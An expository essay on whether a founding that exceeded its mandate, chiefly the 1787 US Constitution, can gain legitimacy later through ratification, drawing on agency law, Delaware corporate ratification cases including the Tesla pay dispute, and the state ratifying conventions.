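# Can a founding that exceeded its mandate become legitimate later?

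## What a later endorsement could repair

In February 1787 the Congress of the United States called a convention for the "sole and express purpose" of revising the Articles of Confederation, the agreement that then joined the thirteen states. The delegates instead wrote a new constitution that would take effect once nine states had approved it, although the Articles required every state legislature to consent to any change. Most Americans accepted that constitution within a few years, and their courts still apply it as the country's highest law.

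Lawyers, historians and philosophers have proposed that a founding that exceeded its mandate could later become legitimate through a ratifying vote, sustained popular support, a court's approval, long duration, the later inclusion of people whom the founders shut out, or good results. Richard Kay, in *The Illegality of the Constitution* (1987), calls the American founding "a blatant and conscious illegality", and much of the later literature starts from that claim. Not everyone agrees that the American case needs repair. Farris (2026), in *Was the Constitution Illegally Adopted?*, argues that the Constitution amounts to a series of amendments under a new name, and that all thirteen states accepted the changed procedure.

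A founding is the creation of a new constitutional order, as distinct from a change made under the rules of the old one. A mandate is the authority that founders received, with its limits of purpose, procedure and time. Ratification is an explicit later act, such as a referendum, that approves what the founders did without authority. Acquiescence is weaker than ratification because people pay the new taxes and obey the new courts without ever being asked to approve the new order.

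Most defences of irregular foundings also rely on constituent power, the authority, usually ascribed to the people, to make or replace a constitution. Nyberg, in *Who Authorizes the Authorizers* (2026), describes it as inherent in a people, so no earlier constitution has to grant it. The idea is attractive because, if the people hold this power, founders who acted without authority can seek it afterwards from the only body that could have granted it.

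The idea has a practical difficulty, however, because a people cannot vote until someone has decided who can vote, what the question is and how large a majority it needs. Zurn describes the resulting regress in *The Logic of Legitimacy*. A legitimate constitution needs a democratic endorsement, which needs procedures, which need their own democratic endorsement, and so on without end. So somebody always acts before the people have authorized anyone. Dyzenhaus (2012), in *Constitutionalism in an old key*, argues that legal theory should do without constituent power, because the concept leaves unclear whether authority lies inside or outside the legal order.

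### Three kinds of legitimacy

"Legitimate" has several meanings, and an event may repair an order's legitimacy in one sense but not in another. The standard division, from the Harvard constitutional lawyer Richard Fallon, is between moral, sociological and legal legitimacy (*Author's Response*, 2020). An order has moral legitimacy if it can change people's moral rights and duties, so that even those who dislike a decision have reason to respect it. This doesn't require perfect justice, which no constitutional order has ever reached. An order has sociological legitimacy if people believe it deserves respect, whether or not they are right. Legal legitimacy depends mostly on legal criteria. For a founding, the relevant criterion is legal validity, which means that an act or a constitution was made according to the legal rules that govern its making.

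A constitutional order can have legal validity, sociological legitimacy or moral legitimacy without having all three. Fallon's example is Nazi Germany in the 1930s, where the regime may have had considerable sociological legitimacy but had no moral legitimacy. An imperial parliament could enact a legally valid constitution for a colony whose people have no vote and regard it as an imposition. That constitution would have only legal validity. A people could also adopt a just constitution by a fair vote that breached the old amendment rules, and a newspaper campaign could then persuade them that the vote was a fraud. Their constitution would have a strong moral claim but little legal validity or sociological legitimacy.

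The three are not independent, though. Fallon argued in *Legitimacy and the Constitution* (2005) that the American Constitution's legal standing today depends more on present acceptance than on the doubtful legality of its ratification. Whether the founders followed the Articles of Confederation is a different legal question from whether American judges now treat the Constitution as law. Later acceptance settles the second question but cannot change what the Articles required in 1787.

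Acceptance is also much easier to establish than moral authority. Soames (2020) points out in *Originalism and Legitimacy* that an observer can describe an order as sociologically legitimate without endorsing it, but cannot call it morally legitimate without doing so. A historian who shows that a population came to revere its constitution has therefore shown that people accepted it, but whether it has moral authority is still an open question.

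### What "retroactive" can mean

The phrase "retroactive legitimation" covers at least three different claims, which an invented case can help distinguish. Suppose a parliament appoints a commission to redraft the electoral law within six months. In March the commission instead proclaims a new constitution. In June one of the constitution's new courts jails a newspaper editor. In September voters approve the constitution by a large margin. Did the court have authority over the editor in June?

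On one view, the commission was right all along. Edmund Randolph of Virginia argued this way in Philadelphia: "There are great seasons when persons with limited powers are justified in exceeding them". His colleague George Mason cited the American envoys who had exceeded their powers in negotiating the 1783 peace treaty with Britain and won lasting honour by it. On this view, the September vote doesn't create a justification and is at most evidence that the commission already had one in March. The defender still has to say what that justification was, perhaps an emergency that parliament could not meet. A large majority six months later is fairly weak evidence of that, since people can come to like an order that nobody needed to impose.

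A bolder claim is that the court lacked authority in June but the vote then changed the standing of what it had done. James Madison wrote in *The Federalist*, a series of essays defending the Constitution, that the people's approval would "blot out antecedent errors and irregularities". Private law has developed a similar idea in detail. Under the rule of relation back, a ratified act counts as authorized from the day it was done, not the day it was approved. Voters who ratify the events of March change only how everyone must treat those events from then on. The difficulty is that the editor had a good complaint in August and has none by October, because other people voted it away. A principal who ratifies an agent's unauthorized purchase is mostly committing his own money, and it is much less obvious that a majority may give up a prisoner's complaint.

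The most modest claim is that the order becomes legitimate only from September and the breach stays a breach. The editor can then demand his release, and probably compensation, but still owes obedience to the same court in future. This claim fits best with theories that ground a constitution in acceptance, since on Kay's account the acceptability that counts "is always a current acceptability". Kay adds that the events behind a constitution may in time acquire respectability from it, rather than lend respectability to it. But respectability is a matter of reputation, and if Americans think well of the Philadelphia delegates because they think well of the Constitution, that does not give the delegates the authority they lacked.

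All of this concerns the legitimacy of the order, which does not settle whether the founders acted legitimately. Edmund Pendleton separated the two questions in the Virginia ratifying convention. He asked the delegates to suppose that the proposed Constitution had dropped from one of the planets, and that the people had found it and sent them to consider adopting it. Would they not have to obey? On that argument, the Constitution's authority comes entirely from those who adopt it, and it hardly matters who wrote it or with what right. Several framers had similarly defended themselves by saying that they could only recommend. Kay correctly notes that this was a concession and did not answer the charge that they had exceeded their powers.

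People may owe obedience to a constitution and still call its drafters usurpers. Conversely, officials who overstep their mandate to prevent a massacre may deserve gratitude, but the constitution they draft has no authority if the population rejects it.

### Why origins might matter little

Some theorists think it is a mistake to look for a valid beginning. Kay bases his version of this view on the work of the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. A city ordinance, for example, is valid because the city enacted it as its charter provides. The charter is valid because a state statute provides for it, and the statute is valid because the legislature passed it in the way the constitution lays down. No higher law makes the constitution law. It is law because of a practice Hart called the rule of recognition, the standard that officials, above all judges, actually use to tell what is law in their country.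 The rule exists only because they accept and use it. In England, the rule was usually summarized as whatever the Queen in Parliament enacts is law.

If that is right, the American founders' failure to find legal authority for a new order was inevitable in one respect, because every legal system ultimately rests on something that law did not authorize. They also broke rules that were in force, which was not inevitable. The same view has two consequences for attempts at repair. First, a court cannot legally validate the constitution that gives it its powers, and Kay explicitly says that neither courts nor legislatures can pronounce authoritatively on this kind of legitimacy. Second, acceptance can fail later, so a constitution that nobody could seriously challenge in its tenth year may be open to attack in its hundredth, once people's values have changed.

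For Kay, origins still matter. People judge a constitution by where they think it came from as well as by its contents, and they may never respect perfectly sensible rules that a foreign conqueror decreed. But this effect depends on how people regard or remember the founding, so a flattering legend would serve as well as a lawful beginning if people believed it. Soames calls the Constitution "a fiction struggling to become fact", authoritative because the Americans who count as its authors take it to be authoritative.

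Joseph Raz, another Oxford philosopher of law, makes a moral claim, whereas Kay's is mainly descriptive. In *Sobre la autoridad y la interpretación de las constituciones*, the Spanish translation of his essay on the subject, Raz accepts that statutes and regulations broadly get their authority from the authority of their makers. If a body had no power to make a regulation, showing that the regulation is good cannot make up for that. But he mentions that in Britain a rule may be valid even though the body that adopted it lacked the power, because it has long stood as a rule of common law. He also rejects the argument that the makers of a first constitution cannot have had authority because no earlier law gave them any. He holds that legal authority is a form of moral authority, and that an earlier rule is not the only thing that can confer it.

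For Raz, however, the validity of an old constitution no longer depends on its authors' standing. He calls such a constitution self-validating, meaning that it is valid because it is in force in the country's practices, as long as it stays within the limits set by moral principles. His reason is that morality excludes some constitutions but leaves many acceptable ones. Ethics does not settle, for example, whether a country should have a president or a prime minister. Some practice has to settle it, and once one has, stability is a good reason to keep to it.

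Both views seem to let usurpers become legitimate simply by holding power until people are used to them. Nyberg objects that obedience may come from prudence or necessity, in which case it confers no legitimacy; someone who complies with the laws of Iran has not thereby accepted the regime. Kay is vulnerable to this objection because he uses "legitimacy" as a catch-all and declines to separate it from habit and fear of sanctions. Fallon is stricter. In a passage that Nyberg quotes, he counts only the belief that a constitution deserves respect for reasons "that go beyond fear of adverse consequences". Even sincere belief is not clean evidence of legitimacy. A government that runs the schools for decades has some influence over what its citizens think of it, and Kay himself admits that a legal system may shape the attitudes on which it rests.

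This does less damage to Kay than it first appears to. He is explaining how a constitution becomes law and keeps its hold on a society, and a usurper's constitution can plainly do both. Acceptance can make a constitution law without entitling it to rule, and Fallon's division exists to keep those two claims separate. Raz does take a moral step, but his moral limits exclude the tyrant, however long he lasts. They do not exclude the founder who takes power by fraud and then governs decently. Perhaps that is the right result for the people who live under the order fifty years later, who need some constitution and have a tolerable one. But it sets a bad precedent for the next ambitious commission, and condemning founders while obeying the order they created will not deter such a commission much if it expects to control the courts that would condemn it.

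One could also argue that acceptance is more than a social fact. *Legitimacy as Affirmation*, a conference paper in political philosophy, argues that citizens who affirm a state in effect license it to use its coercive power against them, and that this carries moral weight even though it is not consent in the usual sense. If so, lasting support is more than a sign that an order has succeeded. But this depends on whether the citizens affirmed the order or merely put up with it. That question matters less on David Hume's view that time itself could give rulers a right.

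### The fallback after rejection

A ratifying vote is explicit consent, which seems to avoid the difficulty, but how much weight that consent deserves depends on what would actually have happened if those asked to ratify had said no.

A voter compares the new constitution with what would happen if it were rejected. If she rates the new constitution at 4 out of ten and the old one at 6, she votes no when a no would bring the old one back. But if the founders have already dissolved the old institutions, and a no would bring civil war, which she rates at 1, she votes yes. Her opinion of the new constitution has not changed. A founder can therefore win the vote by making the alternative worse, without improving the constitution.

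The actual fallback may also differ from the legal one. Defenders of the American Constitution stressed that it would bind only the states that ratified it, so nobody could complain of coercion. But delegates in North Carolina heard the argument that refusal would leave their state isolated. William Lenoir replied that the other states could not break away without violating a solemn compact. He was right about the text of the Articles, but the other states might have broken away anyway, so a hesitant delegate had to weigh the prospect of isolation.

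A vote can be valid even when the alternative is grim. A patient who agrees to an operation because she will otherwise die has still agreed to it, and voters who choose a new constitution because the old state is bankrupt may be choosing freely. But it matters a great deal who caused the bankruptcy. Founders who caused it, or merely threatened to, are like a surgeon who poisoned the patient first. Acquiescence needs the same scrutiny, except that the alternative is whatever happens to people who stop going along.

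A no vote would also have changed nothing if the founders meant to stay in power whatever the result. This is a problem even if the alternative to the new constitution was not frightening. Voters may have sincerely liked the constitution, and their approval is then good evidence of sociological legitimacy. But they had no power to refuse, so their vote cannot have given the founders an authority they would otherwise have lacked.

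## Ratification of unauthorized acts in private law

Agents often exceed their instructions, so private law has developed detailed rules for when later approval can supply the missing authority. Madison similarly claimed that popular approval could blot out irregularities, but courts attach conditions that his phrase leaves out.

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines an agent as someone who agrees to act on behalf of another person, the principal, and under that person's control. The Restatement summarizes American case law and isn't legislation, though courts often follow it. Sections 4.01 to 4.07 cover ratification.

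### A house bought without authority

Suppose Ruth asks Tom to view houses for her and report back. On 1 March he instead signs a contract in her name to buy one from Ortiz for $400,000. Ruth owes Ortiz nothing, because she never authorized the purchase and did nothing to make Ortiz think she had. But if she likes the house, she can ratify the contract. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third Agency* quotes section 4.01, which calls ratification "the affirmance of a prior act done by another". The contract then counts as hers from 1 March, an effect called relation back.

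Only someone for whom Tom acted, or claimed to act, can ratify, so Ruth's sister cannot take over the contract even if she likes the house more than Ruth does. Ruth must also have existed when Tom signed, which is a trivial condition for a human being but not for a company. She also needs legal capacity, but legal systems disagree about when. American, French, Belgian and Dutch law require it only when she ratifies, according to *Ratification* by DeMott, the reporter (principal drafter) of the Restatement. English and Scots law also require that she had it when Tom acted. If Ruth was too ill to have capacity when Tom signed in March but regained it in June, she could ratify under New York law but not under English law.

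She can ratify by writing to Ortiz, or by conduct such as paying the price and moving in, although many American states require a signed document for land. Silence is more ambiguous, but under the North Carolina jury instruction in the UNC School of Government's *Agency* (2019), it can amount to ratification when a principal who has learned the facts doesn't reject the agreement within a reasonable time. South African courts are much stricter and infer ratification only if the principal's conduct has no other reasonable interpretation.

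Accepting a benefit doesn't by itself establish ratification either. DeMott describes a Colorado case in which a lawyer settled his client's injury claim for $25,000 without permission and stole the money. The client recovered $25,000 from a fund that compensates victims of dishonest lawyers, and the insurer argued that by taking it he had ratified the settlement. The court refused to draw that conclusion without more facts, since nothing the client signed mentioned ratification. Citizens who collect a pension from a new regime are in a similar position. The old state may already have owed them the money, and nobody asked them whether they accepted the regime.

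Knowledge matters even when consent is explicit. If Tom knows the cellar floods and keeps quiet, Ruth can escape her approval under section 4.06, provided she didn't realize she was missing something. But if she knows nobody has surveyed the house and approves anyway, she takes the risk.

She must also ratify in time. Under section 4.05, she is too late once Ortiz has withdrawn or circumstances have changed so much that holding him to the bargain would be unfair. Under section 4.07, she must ratify the whole contract or none of it, so she cannot accept the price and reject the clause that lets Ortiz stay until June. If Tom lied to Ortiz to get the deal, ratifying it also makes her responsible for the lies.

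Most of these limits protect Ortiz. DeMott compares the power to ratify to an option, because Ruth can watch the housing market for a month and then decide whether there was a contract. Some legal systems let the other party end the wait. In Germany, Ortiz could demand an answer, and two weeks of silence would count as a refusal. An early draft of the Principles of European Contract Law, a set of model rules, treated silence after such a demand as acceptance, but a later version reversed that rule. The law also protects third parties. If Ortiz leased the house to a tenant on 15 March, section 4.02 prevents Ruth's ratification from wiping out the tenant's rights. This restricts relation back, and the newspaper editor whom a new court jailed before the September vote could invoke a similar limit.

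Ratification ordinarily also releases Tom from Ruth's claims against him, unless she ratified only to avoid a loss, for instance because Tom had already spent her deposit and she could save it only by completing the purchase. He also can't rely on a ratification that he obtained by misrepresentation or duress. French and Belgian law go further and let a principal ratify while expressly reserving her claims against the agent. So in private law a principal can sometimes adopt an act without excusing the agent, just as Pendleton said in Virginia that people may adopt a document without pardoning its authors.

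### Two English cases and a treaty rule

In *Bolton Partners v Lambert* (1889), Lambert offered to buy a company's sugar works, and a director accepted without authority. Lambert withdrew his offer before the company ratified the acceptance. The Court of Appeal still held him to the contract, reasoning that the ratification took effect from the day of the acceptance, so his withdrawal came too late. American law rejects this result. *Authorization By Ratification*, from an older treatise on Chest of Books, explains that if the principal is still free to back out, the other party should be too.

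The disagreement matters for a founding. Suppose the commission proclaims the new constitution in March, a province renounces it in July, and a national vote ratifies it in September. Under the English rule, the vote would apply retroactively and bind the province despite its withdrawal, whereas under the American rule the province would already have left. The American rule seems much better here, because the English rule lets a majority cancel a refusal that people made when nobody had authority over them.

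In *Kelner v Baxter* (1866), Kelner sold wine to the promoters of a hotel company, who bought it on the company's behalf before the company was formed. Once formed, the company purported to ratify the purchase, but it failed before paying. The court held that the promoters had to pay because the company could not ratify a contract made before it existed. Ratification would have related back to the date of the contract, when there was no company to be a party to it.

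American courts are more flexible and let a new company adopt its promoters' contract. Adoption creates a new commitment that takes effect on the day the company agrees, not retroactively.

States follow a version of the same rules. Under Article 8 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), if a person concludes a treaty without authority to represent a state, the act has no legal effect unless that state later confirms it. The International Law Commission, the UN body that drafted the article, gave the example of a 1951 convention on the names of cheeses, which one delegate signed for both Norway and Sweden with authority only from Norway. A treaty is closer to politics than a house purchase is, but the rule still assumes that the state has a government that can confirm or disown its envoy, whereas a founding may decide who the government is.

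### Missing power and disloyalty in companies

Company law separates two defects that arguments about foundings tend to treat as one. Adolf Berle, an American corporate lawyer, wrote in 1931 that courts must ask first whether a company's directors had the power to act, and then whether they used it fairly.

The traditional rule on power distinguished void acts from voidable ones. A voidable act stands until someone with a right to object has it set aside, and ratification can make it valid from the beginning. A void act has no legal effect, so there is nothing to ratify. Chest of Books' *Defences Of Agents Against Their Principals Continued* also excludes acts that directly injure another person from ratification. In Delaware, the state whose law governs most large American companies, shares issued in breach of the company's charter were void, even if the breach was a clerical error and everyone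 had treated the shares as valid for years.

Since 2014, section 204 of Delaware's corporation statute has let a board ratify an act that was defective because of what the statute calls a "failure of authorization". Faegre Drinker's *Ratification of Defective Corporate Acts* lists breaches of the statute, the charter, the bylaws or a contract as examples. The board must identify the act and the defect in a resolution, and if the act originally needed a stockholder vote, the stockholders must approve the ratification too. The act is then treated as valid from its original date. Section 205 lets the Court of Chancery, Delaware's specialist business court, validate a defective act or refuse to. In *Nguyen v. View* (2017), the court held that a company could not use section 204 to ratify share issues that the holder of a majority of the common stock had deliberately refused to approve.

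Companies can ratify void acts because a legislature with authority over them changed the rules for such acts. No comparable body has authority over a founding, unless the old constitution still applies.

Disloyal acts need a different cure from unauthorized ones. In *Corwin v. KKR* (2015), the Delaware Supreme Court held that judges should not second-guess the fairness of a merger if a majority of disinterested stockholders approved it in a fully informed, uncoerced vote and no controlling stockholder stood on both sides of the deal. Lawyers call this cleansing. Open Casebook's *Stockholder Ratification Doctrine* traces the idea to agency law, where a principal who knows all the material facts can consent to conduct that would otherwise be disloyal.

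Litigation over Saba Software in 2017 clarified what counts as coercion. After the company failed to correct its accounts, the federal regulator cancelled the registration of its shares. Stockholders then had to choose between a low merger price and shares they could hardly sell. The Court of Chancery allowed a suit to go ahead on the claim that this choice was coercive, partly because the board's own failure had helped to create it.

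### Tesla's vote on Elon Musk's pay

In January 2018 Tesla's board approved a pay plan that could give its chief executive, Elon Musk, options worth up to $55.8 billion. The options came in twelve blocks, each for 1% of the company's shares and each dependent on one target for Tesla's market value and another for its business performance. Stockholders approved the plan that March, and one of them, Richard Tornetta, sued in June. The Court of Chancery cancelled the plan in January 2024, by which time Tesla had met every target. The court found that Musk had controlled the process that set his pay, that the defendants had not proved the terms fair, and that the stockholders had voted without material information.

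Tesla's board responded by putting the identical plan to a second vote in June 2024. It passed with 72% in favour, according to *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Shareholder Democracy in Musk Salary Dispute* (2025), a press release from the Washington Legal Foundation, which supported Musk's side in court. The defendants asked for judgment in their favour, arguing that stockholders are principals who may adopt any corporate act they like. They added that no stockholders had ever been better informed, since these voters had the court's findings and knew how the company had performed.

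The second argument has some force. If ratification requires knowledge, a vote after a trial ought to be about as good as votes get. Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick nevertheless refused, for four reasons, in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Opinion Awarding Attorney’s Fees and Denying Motion to Revise the Post-Trial Opinion* (2024):

- The defendants had created the new evidence themselves after losing. If courts allowed that, lawsuits would never end.
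- They raised ratification six years into the case and five months after the ruling.
- A vote alone cannot cleanse a deal with a controlling stockholder. At most it shifts the burden of proving unfairness to the plaintiff. Full protection required an independent committee as well as a vote of the minority, and Musk had to accept both before the bargaining began.
- Tesla had told the voters that a yes could "extinguish" claims for breach of duty, which was wrong. Stockholders must know what their vote will do.

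The timing rules are specific to litigation, but the concern behind them also applies to foundings. A wrongdoer who can always hold another vote has little reason to fear a finding against him. The third reason matters more for foundings, because a controller who lets others vote only at the end has already set the terms. McCormick also rejected the premise that stockholders are principals in the full sense. Delaware law treats directors more like trustees and borrows from agency law only by analogy.

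She did not decide whether the vote was coerced. Tesla had warned in its documents that replacing the old pay plan with a new one might bring an accounting charge of more than $25 billion, so even a stockholder who thought the old plan excessive could have had a reason to vote for it. The charge would have made the alternative costly, but it is weak evidence that Musk coerced anyone.

On 19 December 2025 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the cancellation. According to Mondaq's *Delaware Corporate Law at an Inflection Point*, its opinion mentioned three possible routes: rejecting the finding that Musk was a controller subject to strict review, holding that cancellation was the wrong remedy, or holding that the 2024 vote had ratified the plan. The justices differed on liability and took the second route. Cancelling a deal is supposed to put both sides back where they started, but Musk had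 already done six years of work. The court restored the options and awarded Tornetta $1. It left open whether a later vote can cure a breach of loyalty, along with most other questions about controllers and disclosure, as Bell, Kristy and Grasso complain in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Rescission*.

The Washington Legal Foundation's headline about shareholder democracy therefore overstates the vote's role. Musk kept his options because no court could return the work he had done, and the vote did not decide the case. Defenders of an old constitution can similarly argue that nobody can restore the previous order after fifty years of statutes, marriages and land sales. That may be an excellent reason to keep the constitution, but it does not show that anyone authorized it.

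Delaware's legislature has since loosened the rule on controllers. Under a 2025 amendment, approval by either an independent committee or a vote of disinterested stockholders is enough for most deals not already in litigation. The vote must still be informed and uncoerced.

### Six tests of a valid ratification

The agency and company cases together yield six tests, which can be put to a founding as follows.

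1. The principal existed when the agent acted, and the agent claimed to act for it. A general who seizes power in his own name fails this test, however popular he becomes.
2. The principal knew the material facts, including what a yes would do to its claims against the agent. Voters who believe they are approving a new parliament, and don't know that the text also pardons its drafters, have not ratified the pardon.
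3. The principal had the capacity to decide. For a people this plausibly means an electorate that can meet, argue and have its votes counted honestly.
4. The approval came in time, before others had withdrawn or acquired rights that it would destroy.
5. The approval covered the whole act, including the means by which the agent brought it about.
6. The principal was free to refuse, and the agent had not made refusal ruinous. A vote under an order that AI systems enforced would have to meet this condition too.

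A flawed approval can still have some effect. An agent who obtains ratification by fraud cannot benefit from it, but the deceived principal may still choose to uphold the transaction. By the same reasoning, founders who lied to voters could not cite the referendum to defend themselves, but the voters could still choose to keep the constitution once they learned the truth.

In the house purchase, the fifth test protects Ortiz, who would otherwise lose the terms he bargained for. A constitutional referendum usually has no one in his position. Requiring voters to accept or reject the whole text then protects the drafters, who can tie a popular land reform to ten extra years in office for themselves. A people would often be better off ratifying in parts.

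### Where the analogy fails for a people

The court in *Kelner* knew the day on which the hotel company began to exist because its incorporation was recorded, but there is no such record for a people. The delegates of 1787 went to Philadelphia as agents of their states, and it was disputed whether a single American people then existed to ratify what they did. If a founding creates the people in whose name the founders act, the first test fails and relation back is unavailable. One reply is that a people can exist before it has a constitution, as those who believe in constituent power must hold. But the founders usually decide who may vote, and that electorate may not match the people that existed before.

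The American doctrine of adoption offers a better solution. A people that came into being with its constitution could still adopt it, with effect from the day of adoption. This supports only the most modest of the three claims about retroactive legitimation, but that may be enough for most constitutions.

Dissenters are a harder problem, because Ruth decides only for herself. Companies seem a closer comparison, since a majority of shares can bind the rest. But stockholders chose to buy into an organization with known voting rules, and they can sell their shares much more easily than citizens can leave a country. Even in a company, the majority cannot give away everything. After a *Corwin* vote, a stockholder can still sue over a transaction so one-sided that it amounts to waste. In the Tesla case, the law professor Charles Elson argued that restoring Musk's options was a gift that needed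 unanimous consent, though McCormick did not have to decide that point. If company law limits a majority of stockholders in this way, it is hard to see why a majority of voters could waive the jailed editor's complaint.

A principal can also normally sue. The Restatement requires an agent to act only within his authority, and if Tom doesn't, Ruth can take him to a court he doesn't run. Her silence is some evidence of consent because she could have sued. Silence under a government that appoints the judges is much weaker evidence, even if it lasts for decades.

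Seven hours after the January 2024 ruling, Musk announced that Tesla would hold a vote on moving its legal home to Texas. This was as close as a private person can come to changing the court that judges him. Tornetta asked the Delaware judges to intervene, and they declined only because Tesla told them the move would not affect its existing liabilities. The founders of a new constitution, however, can abolish the old courts without having to make any promises.

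## The Philadelphia Convention and the change of ratifying body

The Articles of Confederation came into force in March 1781, when the last of the thirteen states approved them. Article XIII declared the union perpetual and allowed a change to the Articles only if Congress agreed to it and the "Legislatures of every State" confirmed it afterwards, so a single state could block any change. When Congress asked in 1781 for power to levy an import duty, known as the impost, twelve states consented but Rhode Island refused, so Congress could not collect it.

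Congress kept to this procedure when it endorsed a convention in February 1787, asking for alterations that would take effect "when agreed to in Congress and confirmed by the states". In Article VII of the new Constitution, the delegates instead gave the decision to state conventions and lowered the number of states required to nine. The Constitution would take effect only among the states that ratified it.

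Both changes made practical sense. In *The Super-Legality of the Constitution*, the historian Jack Rakove points out that the thirteen states had never unanimously accepted an amendment, and that legislatures were unlikely to approve a plan that reduced their own power. Rhode Island had not even sent delegates to Philadelphia. Rakove suggests that if the framers had to break Article XIII to proceed without Rhode Island, they had little reason to follow the rest of it.

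### What the delegates' commissions allowed

Robert Natelson, a legal historian, rejects the charge that the delegates ignored Congress's instruction to revise the Articles, arguing in the Independence Institute's *The Constitutional Convention Did Not Exceed Its Power* that they didn't work for Congress. In September 1786, delegates from five states met at Annapolis to discuss trade and proposed a second convention with a wider agenda. Virginia and New Jersey then invited the other states, and each state that accepted gave its delegates a written commission. Seven states had done so before Congress acted. Natelson reads those commissions as broad enough to allow an entirely new system, because "constitution" in the eighteenth century meant a country's whole political system and not just one document. Congress only recorded its "opinion" that a convention limited to revision was expedient,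 which he thinks had no legal force.

By Natelson's count, ten of the twelve participating states gave their delegates broad commissions, while Massachusetts and New York limited theirs to amending the Articles. Two of New York's three delegates left early, saying the convention was exceeding its instructions, and the third, Alexander Hamilton, signed only as an individual. So the only signers who arguably broke their instructions were Nathaniel Gorham and Rufus King of Massachusetts.

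This count is too low. Delaware's legislature had forbidden its delegates to give up the rule of one vote per state in Congress, but they signed a constitution that gave Virginia ten seats in the first House of Representatives and Delaware one. Bruce Ackerman and Neal Katyal argued in "Our Unconventional Founding" (1995) that the whole process was illegal. Farris, in *Defying conventional wisdom*, replies separately to what he calls "the Delaware claim." Kay also describes the restrictive instructions as more common than Natelson does. When Edmund Randolph proposed a new national government in the convention's first week, opponents objected that Congress's resolution and the instructions of several delegations allowed only revision of the Articles of Confederation.

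Natelson is probably right that most delegates could lawfully propose a new system, but the power to propose one does not include the power to decide how many states must accept it. Under the Annapolis report, which started the process, the "Legislatures of every State" were to confirm the result. So the breadth of the delegates' commissions does not justify Article VII. To defend it, Natelson has to argue instead that the states were free to negotiate outside the Articles altogether.

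### From Congress to the state conventions

On 28 September 1787, eleven days after the delegates finished, Congress voted unanimously to send the Constitution to the state legislatures so that each could call a convention. Supporters of the Constitution, who called themselves Federalists, had wanted a yes-or-no vote with no discussion of amendments. Congress instead passed the document on without endorsing it.

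Some Pennsylvanians did not want to wait even for that. Hugh Henry Brackenridge told the state assembly that the Confederation and its amendment rules were already under "sentence of death". When opponents of a quick convention stayed away to deny the assembly a quorum, Federalists had two of them dragged to the chamber and kept there until the vote. In *The Founding Revisited*, a review of Pauline Maier's history of the ratification campaign, Klarman (2011) reports her view that the tactic backfired and made people more suspicious of the Constitution. In Massachusetts, opponents accepted defeat more easily because they thought the Federalists had heard them out.

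The small states mostly ratified by large majorities. They had won equal votes in the Senate, and they could hardly survive alone. The result was close in several other states.

| Convention | Vote | States already in | Switched votes needed for a majority against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts, February 1788 | 187–168 | 5 | 10 |
| Virginia, June 1788 | 89–79 | 9 | 6 |
| New York, July 1788 | 30–27 | 10 | 2 |
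| Rhode Island, May 1790 | 34–32 | 12 | 2 |

Eighteen of the 580 delegates who voted in Massachusetts, Virginia and New York could have reversed the results in those states by changing their votes. Klarman doubts that the union could have succeeded without these three, which were among the five largest states. New Hampshire would probably have voted no in February 1788 if Federalists had not adjourned its convention before the vote. It met again in June and became the ninth state to ratify.

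Federalists won Massachusetts by promising to support amendments after ratification, and every later state attached its own list of proposals. But they refused to make ratification conditional on those amendments or to hold a second convention, so delegates with doubts had to approve the text first and trust the promise. Many Federalists lost interest in amendments once they had won. Madison, who had made the same promise to get elected to the new Congress, insisted on keeping it, which led to the Bill of Rights and its protection of liberties such as freedom of the press. He left out nearly all the proposals to change the structure of the government or limit its powers, including the restrictions on Congress's power to tax that some delegates had hoped for when they voted yes.

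The campaign was also rather lopsided. Only twelve of the more than ninety newspapers and magazines then in circulation printed much criticism of the Constitution. In South Carolina, coastal districts with fewer than 29,000 people sent 143 delegates to the state's ratifying convention, while the backcountry, with almost four times as many people, sent 93, so the coast had about six times as many delegates per person. Klarman thinks a national referendum could have gone either way.

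Natelson disagrees, arguing that the framers chose the number nine so that the Constitution could never take effect without the support of a majority of American voters, because any nine states would contain a majority of citizens. By the framers' own allocation of seats in the first House, any nine states did have a majority, though it could be as narrow as one seat. The four largest delegations had 32 of the 65 seats, which left 33 for the other nine states. The first nine states to ratify had 43. But these are majorities of seats, and seats depended partly on the number of enslaved people in a state. A convention could also approve by a single vote, so bare majorities in nine states with barely half the population might represent little more than a quarter of it. The rule therefore had some value in ensuring wide geographical support, but it could not guarantee a majority of voters.

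Two states declined to ratify in 1788. North Carolina's convention voted by 183 to 83 in August to put off ratification and ask for amendments and a second convention. Rhode Island's legislature refused to call a convention and instead put the question to voters in town meetings on 24 March, the only popular vote held on the Constitution in any state. Ballotpedia's *Rhode Island Ratification of U.S. Constitution Question (March 1788)* gives the certified count as 237 in favour and 2,708 against. Federalists boycotted the meetings and fewer than half of those eligible took part, so opinion was less lopsided than the 8% to 92% result.

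### How the ninth state changed the choice

Under Article XIII, the last state to consent had the most bargaining power, because no amendment could pass without it. New York had used this power when it agreed to a later version of the impost only if its own officials collected the duty and people could pay it in the state's paper money. Under Article VII, once nine states had ratified, a state that held out could no longer stop the new government and could only decide whether to join it.

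A state that stayed out faced possible trade sanctions and the loss of military protection, and it would have no say in the first Congress, which was going to choose the site of the capital. Klarman thinks New York probably ratified only because ten states had already done so. Virginia's delegates felt less pressure because they voted four days after New Hampshire and had not yet heard that it had ratified.

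The rule also put pressure on states that voted earlier. Suppose the voter who rated the new constitution at 4, the old one at 6 and the ruinous alternative at 1 is now a delegate, and the ruinous alternative is exclusion from the union. If at least nine other states will ratify, voting yes gains her 3 points, because she gets the new constitution instead of exclusion. If exactly eight others will ratify, her state decides the matter, and voting yes loses her 2 points, because voting no would keep the Articles. If fewer than eight will ratify, the Articles survive whatever she does. She should therefore vote yes whenever 3*p* > 2*q*, where *p* is the probability that at least nine others ratify and *q* is the probability that exactly eight do.

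So she may rationally vote for a constitution she likes less than the existing one, only because she expects others to vote for it. If delegates in several states reason like this, they could all ratify a constitution that most of them would have rejected if each had been sure the others would reject it too. No one can tell how many delegates reasoned this way. Many sincerely wanted the Constitution, and others believed the Articles were collapsing anyway. George Washington saw "no Alternative" to adoption except anarchy. Opponents called such fears exaggerated, and Klarman finds it hard to know how serious the danger was.

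North Carolina reconsidered and joined in November 1789. Congress threatened Rhode Island with trade sanctions in the spring of 1790, and the state's convention ratified in May by two votes.

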